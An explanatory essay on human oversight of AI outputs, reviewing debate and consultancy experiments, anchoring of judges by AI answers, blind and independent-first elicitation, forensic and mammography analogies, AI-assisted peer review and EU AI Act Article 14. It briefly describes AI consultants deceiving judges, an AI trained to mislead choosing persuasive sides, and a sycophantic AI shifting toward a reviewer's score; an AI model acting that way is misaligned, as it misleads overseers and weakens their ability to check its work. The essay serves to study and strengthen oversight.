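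Even a judge who hasn't seen the answer can often guess it. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, gives the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a powerful AI is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human goals. She knows what the AI will claim, and may already expect a generally competent system to be right. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, because the AI's position influences her before any oversight method begins.

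### The first experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a story they could not read. The debaters and consultants had the story and could quote from it. When people played these roles, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. When AIs played them, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell which method worked better. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

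Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who had read the same story could have pointed to that evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. AI judges reached 76% with debate and 54% without it, according to Quanta Magazine.

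Persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered their accuracy. To see how, take a made-up example in which a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. If judges accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, they are correct 70% of the time (half of 80% plus half of the 60% of wrong answers they reject). If a more persuasive consultant raises the acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, their accuracy falls to 65% (half of 90% plus half of 40%).

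If the consultant chose its own side and was right 90% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy from 78% to 85%, even though the judges would accept 60% of its errors instead of 40%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker AIs and tested a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no source hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they could not have seen otherwise.

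### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Participants first recorded an answer and their confidence in it. They then spent three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and answered again.

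Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. People with mainstream views did worst with a consultant, and their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptics improved under both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

The consultancy results depended on who was right at the start:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
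|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

When consultants argued for a wrong answer against judges who had the correct one, they persuaded about half of those judges to switch. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges changed sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant contradicted them, although the paper reports that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. The analysts in the Anthropic study switched at about the same rate when their agent argued for the other side.

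Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with low confidence in their first answer. Of their correct first answers, 40.7% became wrong after consultancy, compared with 11.8% after debate. Among the most confident judges, the figures were 26.7% and 13.1%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person judged only one case, so earlier debates could not influence their judgement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific claim for three rounds, writing simultaneously because earlier research suggested that a judge may favour whoever speaks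 second.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain from debate may have come from misinformed people becoming unsure and guessing, since the debate group started below 50%. The percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between groups.

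Confidence was a more useful signal here than it had been for the pathologists. In Carro and colleagues' debate and group-discussion conditions combined, judges with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. But judges were that confident in only 27.6% of their judgements.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy further, from 13.1% to 8.1%.

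In 2023, debates between AIs helped human judges no more than AI consultants did. In two newer experiments, human judges improved after AI debates but did not improve overall after consultancy. Both experiments also recorded what each person believed beforehand, which shows whether a method corrects mistaken judges or only preserves correct answers. Neither experiment let the consultant choose which side to argue.

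### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who always defers to the consultant is therefore right half the time, whereas one who defers to a good AI in ordinary use is right much more often.

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been 72%, slightly higher than the 70.1% for debate. Accepting all of the consultant's answers would have produced 75% accuracy.

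Debate would still have been much better at catching errors. If the AI's mistakes fell on claims no harder than the rest, about 70% of judges would have been right after a debate when the AI was wrong, compared with 37% after a consultancy. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid missing errors might choose debate even though it gives fewer correct answers overall.

Recchia and colleagues point out that the equal split also gives researchers as much data on wrong consultants as on right ones. One reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a forum post on the choice of baseline, adds that overseers may eventually concentrate on the cases where an AI is most likely to be wrong. In those cases, its chance of being right could be close to 50%.

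Roger argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead. In his version, developers train the AI to choose the side and write the justification that a judge will find most convincing. Suppose its best case for the correct answer would convince a judge 70% of the time, and its best case for the wrong answer 60%. Even an AI with the goal of misleading people would learn to argue for the correct answer, because that earns a higher score. Anyone who then took its chosen side as the answer would be right. If a coin flip chose the AI's side, judges would be right only 55% of the time (half of 70% plus half of 40%).

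Akbir Khan, lead author of the 2024 debate experiment, disputes the assumption that the truth is more convincing. In a reply to the post, he argues that non-experts who hear only one side will have great difficulty telling truth from lies. He says he could make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge in a consultancy, who hears only one case, might accept either, but a judge in a debate would have to compare them.

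Suppose judges accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when an AI argued for it, but accepted the right answer only 60% of the time. In open consultancy, the AI could choose to argue for the wrong answer every time, and judges would then be right 30% of the time. If a coin flip decided which answer the AI argued for, they would be right 45% of the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should decide at random instead of consulting an AI, but an overseer would rarely know it in advance.

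Roger's procedure also requires judges to resist the AI's influence even though they know its answer. During training, they have to rate each argument as if a coin flip had chosen the side, and give no weight to the fact that the AI chose it. Judges who came to trust the AI completely would give every argument the highest score, so the training would have no further effect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids forcing an AI to defend an answer it thinks false. A stronger model gives an answer, which a critic examines in the debate version but not in the consultancy version. This cleaner comparison favoured debate. However, the experiment tested debate mainly as a way of scoring answers for training, not as help for a human overseer.

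### When people know the AI's answer

Mathematical guarantees for debate don't show whether it protects an anchored judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the formal analyses treat the human's judgements as correct by definition. It proposes guarantees that depend instead on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anchoring could make people carry out checks incorrectly more often.

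Recchia and colleagues tested human judges who learned an AI's answer. They first re-examined an optimistic result from 2022. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions, both factual ones and ones about long stories, better than either the people or the model alone.

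On the factual questions, people who finished with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who finished with the wrong answer had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

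That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses between two options on the rest, and so gets 70 right. The model also gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she uses her own answers for the 40 and the model's for the other 60, she gets 82 right without evaluating a single argument. Once a better model answers those 40 questions correctly too, she no longer adds anything.

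The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people probably also talk for longer about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where a five-minute limit kept people from reading the full story and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. The later conference version of *Confirmation bias* says only that the strategy may explain some of the gain on factual questions.

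#### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers most people would not know, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four questions with two options each. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave final probabilities. The researchers told them the model was usually right. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions.

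Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) calls a similar arrangement double consultancy. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side sees or rebuts the other's case, so comparing double consultancy with debate shows how much the rebuttals add.

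| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| After the conversation, without the two arguments | 69% |
| After the conversation, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Accepting the model's direct answer every time | 75% |

The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and neither the people who read them nor those who didn't did better than the model alone. But the arguments weakened the model's influence. On average, people who had read them multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for those who hadn't. Someone who began undecided would end up 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments and 83% sure without them.

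When the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who hadn't (p < 0.001), and they were no less accurate when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate also helped AI judges when the model favoured the wrong answer, but made them less accurate when the model was right.

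Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 (37.5%) of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to overrule it. In another 40, people noticed contradictions, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

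Half of the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no significant effect. Participants would win the bonus if an AI imitating their strategy for questioning the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody won it. A more direct reward for correct answers might have worked better.

Participants read the two arguments before they asked the model anything, so the benefit may depend on reading both sides before learning the AI's answer. To find out whether debate can help judges who already know that answer, researchers would have to reveal it first and then show the debate to half of the judges.

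#### Research after seeing the answer

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

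Participants scored 74% without this guidance and 73% with it. After about 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to help, which may be why the guidance made no difference.

The research increased people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, although a wrong answer can contain many true claims. In their example, GPT-4 translates most of a Lojban sentence before it reaches the one word that distinguishes the two options. Confirming the rest of the translation wouldn't show which option was right.

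Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose a claim always passes a check when GPT-4's answer is right, and passes 90% of the time when the answer is wrong. After four passes, a rational person who began 75% sure of the answer would be 82% sure. The increase alone doesn't prove bias, but it shows that checking claims one by one can make a wrong answer look better.

The first 67 participants had instructions to spend any spare time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer, which may have encouraged this kind of checking. The other 39 had no such instruction and could earn $15 for each correct answer, yet their confidence in wrong answers rose too.

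Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have raised the scores of weak participants and lowered those of strong ones. But the group was very small, and people were not randomly assigned to it.

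All 106 participants recorded their own probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, but this did not stop them from becoming more confident in its mistakes. Most of them probably had little basis for their initial estimates, because the questions were chosen to be outside their knowledge. An initial judgement may offer more protection when the overseer has evidence for it.

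## How can judgements be collected before anyone's position is revealed?

In the simplest independent-first procedure, the overseer records a judgement before seeing the AI's. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did this, each giving a probability before they saw GPT-4's output. Stricter versions also hide the overseer's judgement from the AI, or collect judgements from several people and AIs before any of them sees the others'.

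### The person first, then the AI

For the reviewer who checks an AI's scores for summaries of medical articles, the procedure has five steps:

1. The system shows her the article and the summary, but not the AI's score or explanation.
2. She records her own score, her confidence in it and her main reasons.
3. The system locks this entry and stores it with the time.
4. The system shows her the AI's score and explanation.
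5. She records a final score. If it differs from her first, she writes down what changed her mind.

The log contains both of her scores, the AI's score and the reasons for each. She usually settles any disagreement herself, so the procedure needs only one person per item. Seeing the AI's score can still influence her final one, but the locked first score lets her organisation calculate her switch rate and weight of advice.

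This procedure hides the AI's judgement from the person, but it may not hide her judgement from the AI. If a sycophantic AI sees her score before giving its own, it may move towards her score, and their agreement would then mean little.

### Parallel blind elicitation

Parallel blind elicitation hides each judgement from the other party:

1. The organisation fixes the question, the materials and the form of the answer in advance, so that the two judgements are comparable.
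2. The overseer records an answer, her confidence and her reasons.
3. The AI records the same three things in a new session that contains none of her notes, messages or earlier answers.
4. The system locks both entries, then reveals them together.
5. If the answers match, the item passes, although someone checks a random sample of these items anyway.
6. If the answers differ, the item goes to an adjudicator who made neither judgement.

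The overseer has to give her reasons before the reveal because she may repeat the AI's reasons afterwards, as most analysts in the farming study did. Her confidence may also rise once she sees the AI's answer, as the pathologists' did. Step 5 includes a random check because the overseer and the AI can make the same mistake.

An organisation also has to decide whether and when to tell the adjudicator which answer came from the AI. If she knows, she may defer to the AI without weighing the reasons, but otherwise she can't use its track record, which is evidence about who is right. One compromise is to have her judge the item unaided, then read both sets of reasons without their sources, and learn the sources last. The log would record her view at each stage.

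If the correct answer later becomes known, the organisation can add it to the log. Over time, the log shows how often the overseer and the AI are each right on a given kind of case.

### Several judges and more than one round

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects judgements from a group of experts without a meeting that a senior or talkative member could dominate. Estimate-talk-estimate is a variant in which the experts do talk, but only after each has recorded a first estimate. With AIs among the participants, the steps are:

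1. Each person and each AI privately records an estimate, with confidence and reasons.
2. When all the entries are in, a facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons without names.
3. In the Delphi method, participants read this material and remain anonymous. In estimate-talk-estimate, they discuss it openly.
4. Each participant privately records a second estimate.
5. In the Delphi method, steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds or until the estimates stop changing.
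6. A rule chosen in advance, such as taking the median, turns the last round into a result.

Only the facilitator sees the first estimates before step 2. The Delphi method also hides who gave which estimate until the end, whereas participants in estimate-talk-estimate may reveal this as soon as they start talking. The log records every round. Neither method needs an adjudicator, because the rule produces a result even if people still disagree.

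Judgements are independent only in the first round, before anyone sees the others' scores. Suppose three reviewers score a summary 8, 7 and 4, the AI scores it 5, and after a discussion all four settle on 6. The second-round scores are unanimous, but the first-round scores are a better guide to how uncertain the result is, so the record should include both.

Several copies of one AI model should count as a single participant. They are likely to make the same mistakes, and under a median rule five copies could outvote four people.

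### Why independence has value

Averaging several estimates improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how far the judges make the same errors. If n judgements have equal variance, and the correlation between any two of them is r, then:

variance of the average = variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula comes from adding up the judgements. The variance of the sum has n variance terms, one for each judge, and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to r times the variance of a single judgement. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n².

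Suppose two judges' estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 100 × 1/2 = 50, a standard deviation of 7.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 100 × 1.8/2 = 90, a standard deviation of 9.5, so the second judge adds very little. Even the average of ten judges whose errors have that correlation has a standard deviation of 9.1, which is higher than the 7.1 for two independent judges.

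Showing an overseer the AI's estimate creates this kind of correlation. Suppose a reviewer and an AI start with independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewer then moves halfway towards the AI's estimate. Her final estimate has a standard deviation of 7.1, the same as the average of the two original estimates. But if her organisation treats her final estimate and the AI's as independent and averages them, it counts the AI's estimate twice. The AI's estimate then gets three quarters of the weight, and the standard deviation rises to 7.9.

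Blinding removes only the correlation that comes from influence. People and AIs can also make the same mistakes because the same evidence misleads them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined six published datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, independent human and machine decisions matched more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Averaging does not remove shared errors either, because if every judge scores summaries 2 points too high, the average will also be 2 points too high.

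### What a blind comparison reveals

When a question has two possible answers, collecting judgements independently makes disagreements visible. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 of 100 items, the reviewer is right on 80, and their errors are independent. If each answers without seeing the other's answers, they disagree on 26 items, which include 8 of the AI's 10 errors. The other 2 errors stay hidden because the reviewer made the same mistake.

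Now suppose, for illustration, that she sees the AI's answer first and that this turns 60% of those disagreements into agreements, regardless of who was right.

| | Both answer blind | She sees the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 26 | 10.4 |
| AI errors among the disagreements | 8 | 3.2 |
| Agreements | 74 | 89.6 |
| Wrong answers among the agreements | 2 | 6.8 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 86% |

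Her own answers become more accurate because the AI is usually right. But only 3.2 of the AI's 10 errors are still visible, and when she and the AI agree, they are now wrong 7.6% of the time instead of 2.7%. An organisation that looked only at her accuracy would think showing her the AI's answers had improved its oversight.

### Who settles the disagreements?

The blind comparison produces a list of 26 disputed items but doesn't show which 8 are the AI's errors. If the adjudicator sides with the AI every time, the final answers are 90% accurate, the same as without the reviewer. The AI is right on 18 of the 26 disputed items (69%), so the adjudicator has to be right on more than 18 for the procedure to improve on the AI's accuracy.

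Berger and colleagues analysed a simple way of settling disagreements, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person's decision is final. When all errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy, the result is right with probability:

(person × AI) + (person × (1 − AI) × person) + ((1 − person) × AI × person)

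Here "person" and "AI" stand for their accuracy. The first term covers items that the first person and the AI both get right. The second covers items where the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and the third covers items where the first person is wrong and the second agrees with the AI. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the total is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. This arrangement needs an average of 1.26 people per item. A majority vote among three people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, would need an average of 2.32 people per item and be right 89.6% of the time.

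Results on real data were less favourable. In the six datasets, the hybrid confirmation tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But in every dataset it was less accurate than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues obtained these results by recombining decisions that people had already made, so nobody worked as a tiebreaker.

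The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that the second person is as accurate on disputed items as on the others. In five of the six datasets, people's decisions correlated more closely with each other than with the machine's, so a case that misled the first person was likely to mislead the second too. If the second person in the example is right on only 60% of the 26 disputed items, overall accuracy falls to 87.6%, below the AI's 90%.

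An adjudicator is more likely to do better than the AI if she has something the first reviewer lacked, such as specialist knowledge, more time or access to the original data. For a disputed summary, she might read the full trial report instead of the published article. This is practical because she handles 26 items instead of 100.

Some organisations also care more about one kind of error than the other. A skin cancer AI produces a probability, and the clinic chooses the threshold above which it counts as a warning. With a low threshold, the AI flags almost every image, so a case usually passes as benign only if two people independently judge it benign. With a high threshold, a cancer diagnosis usually needs two people. Berger and colleagues note that the clinic can choose any threshold between these extremes, whereas a majority vote among people offers only one balance of missed cancers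 and false alarms.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they know about a suspect before they examine the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

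Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. She studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print and comparing the two. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, she has to document any change to her first analysis, and the procedure restricts which changes she may make.

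An expanded version covers other kinds of information and evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. Other relevant information follows, ordered by how objective, relevant and potentially biasing it is.

The FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that attributes the change at least partly to an official finding that circular reasoning contributed to the error.

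In AI oversight, the AI's answer corresponds to the suspect's print. A reviewer following the same rules would list a summary's faults before seeing the AI's score. She could add a fault afterwards, but the record would show that she noticed it only after seeing the score.

The method is easier to apply in a laboratory, where someone else can hold back part of the file. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it remains unclear how investigators could use the method at a crime scene. They presumably need to know something about the incident before they arrive, just as someone supervising an AI agent needs to know what it has already done.

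A second examiner may also verify the first one's conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a proficiency test in which a participant wrongly declared a match. The participant noted that a qualified colleague had verified his conclusions "independently, but not blinded" and had agreed without further discussion.

The same paper reports the only empirical study of verification in firearms examination. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when she didn't know the first one's conclusion. If 2% of verifiers who knew the conclusion disagreed, about 9% of those who didn't know it would. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study shows that knowing a colleague's conclusion suppresses disagreement, but not how many of the extra disagreements were correct, because it used casework,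 where the truth is often unknown.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening uses independent judgements on a large scale. Berger and colleagues note that European Union guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Programmes differ in whether the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* analysed 99,013 screening mammograms, each read by two radiologists who didn't know each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but also meant recalling 530 more women who didn't have cancer.

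About 21% of the women recalled by the first readers had cancer, compared with 13% of those recalled only by the second. Here too, disagreements contain valuable corrections but also many false alarms. The study compared two blind readers with one, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from blinding.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined the effect of blinding second readers to the first reader's decision, in a programme where disagreements go to arbitration for a further decision. Second readers who could see the first decision appeared to copy some of the recalls. Because the two readers then agreed, these cases skipped arbitration and more healthy women were recalled. When second readers were blinded, a slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer. The effect on the number of cancers found was unclear.

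The effects of blinding depend on how a screening programme handles disagreements between readers. If it recalls every woman on whom the readers disagree, earlier research suggests that blinding increases both the number of cancers found and the number of false alarms. Arbitration can remove some of those false alarms, but only if the arbitrator can see that the readers disagreed.

### Peer review with a delayed AI report

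Scientific conferences have begun to apply similar rules to AI. Every paper that reached full review at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received one AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. The AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score and did not recommend acceptance or rejection.

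AAAI hid the AI review from a paper's human reviewers until they had submitted their own. According to its instructions, they could read the AI review once the paper was rejected in the first phase or, if it advanced, when its authors were invited to respond. Reviewers could then revise their reviews and ratings. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) leaves differences between the AI and human reviews to this stage, when authors respond and the human reviewers try to reach a consensus.

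Senior committee members and area chairs, who settled disagreements and recommended which papers to accept, could see the AI review as soon as it existed. The conference could have asked them to record a provisional recommendation based on the human reviews alone before showing them the AI review.

In a survey after the reviews, 13.8% of committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that it had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Biswas and colleagues warn that respondents chose whether to take part. People can also misjudge what influenced them, and no group saw the AI review first, so the 13.8% doesn't measure how well the delay worked.

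Leaving out the AI's score gives reviewers no number to anchor on, but a long list of serious weaknesses still suggests a verdict. Leaving out the score also makes agreement harder to measure. To count disagreements as in the 100-item example, the conference would have needed to have the AI record a score, then hide it until the human reviewers had submitted theirs.

At ICLR 2025, reviewers received optional AI suggestions about the clarity, tone and specificity of their initial reviews after submitting them (*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, 2026). Reviewers judged the paper first, but the AI was given their reviews, so its comments were not an independent opinion of the paper. The planned Alignment journal is meant to give reviewers an AI report on the paper itself, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, to avoid anchoring.

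The journal also plans to let reviewers use any AI tools, provided they disclose it. A reviewer could ask a chatbot for its opinion before writing her report, in which case delaying the official AI report wouldn't keep her judgement independent. Even a ban wouldn't guarantee independence, since Biswas and colleagues report that some reviewers use AI against explicit guidance. A log that records only when the official AI report appeared is therefore not enough to show that a judgement was independent.

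*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score. Before forming their own judgements, people record where they agree and disagree with the critique and what it left out. In the other, people write critiques and an AI rates the paper based on each one. The people and AIs in each track do not see the other track's work, and the conference chair makes the final decision.

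The tracks are independent, but people in the first track still read the AI's critique before forming their own view. Wang and colleagues tried the arrangement on one borderline paper. All four people who checked the AI's critique found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two chose to consult the paper itself. Someone who reads only the critique can judge whether it is coherent but is unlikely to notice what it missed.

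NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planned a randomised experiment for 2026. Participating reviewers work on some papers without assistance and on others with a language model available throughout, with or without structured guidance. The area chairs who assess the reviews don't know which ones were AI-assisted. The experiment can show how access to an AI changes reviews, but not whether it matters when reviewers get that access, because no reviewer has to submit a judgement before using the model.

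### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't generally require overseers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but an organisation could meet this requirement with training and warnings while still showing them the AI's answer first.

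The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a surveillance camera to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

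These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The two-person rule resembles double reading, but both people start from the AI's proposed match, which can influence them in the same direction even if they don't see each other's conclusions. In the simulated facial recognition searches, randomly assigned similarity scores swayed people's judgements of whether two faces matched.

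In forensic science, an evidence line-up requires the examiner to pick the correct reference sample from a set that includes samples known to be wrong. A
 similar procedure could hide the AI's choice from a person verifying a face match. They would see the camera image beside the AI's candidate and several similar-looking people, without being told which one the AI chose, and could answer "none of these". If two people working separately both picked the AI's candidate, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than if both had confirmed a match they had already been shown.

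## Do people decide better when they commit before seeing the AI's answer?

Overseers who record a judgement first usually see the AI's answer afterwards and decide again, so recording it doesn't guarantee a better final decision. Researchers test whether it helps by comparing the final decisions of people who answer before seeing the AI's answer with those of people who see it from the start.

Changing the order can affect how often people agree with the AI, how often they accept its wrong answers, how often they reject its correct ones, and how often their final answers are right. It is easy to mistake a fall in agreement for an improvement. For a yes-or-no decision:

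final accuracy = (share of cases the AI gets right × rate of following it on those) + (share it gets wrong × rate of rejecting it on those)

Suppose the AI is right about 90 summaries and wrong about 10, and that committing first leads a reviewer to catch 2 more of its errors but also to reject 5 more of its correct answers. She agrees with the AI less often, but makes 3 more mistakes overall.

A fair test of whether committing first helps compares the final answers of people who commit before seeing the AI's answer with those of people who see it from the start, and separates the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Switch rates can't be used for this comparison, because people who see the AI's answer from the start have no earlier answer to switch from.

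### Accepting fewer wrong answers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. The study showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

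Three designs hid the AI's suggestion at first. In one, participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds to see it. In the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each participant tried two designs.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
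|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. These averages imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the immediate designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led people to use less of the AI's good advice. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

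The figures combine three forcing designs, only one of which asked people for an answer before showing the AI's, so they don't isolate the effect of committing first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so waiting 30 seconds for the AI's answer may have helped as much as recording one's own.

According to the paper's summary, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't like or trust them significantly less. They liked working without an AI least of all. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly a correlation between liking and trusting a design more and doing worse when the AI was wrong.

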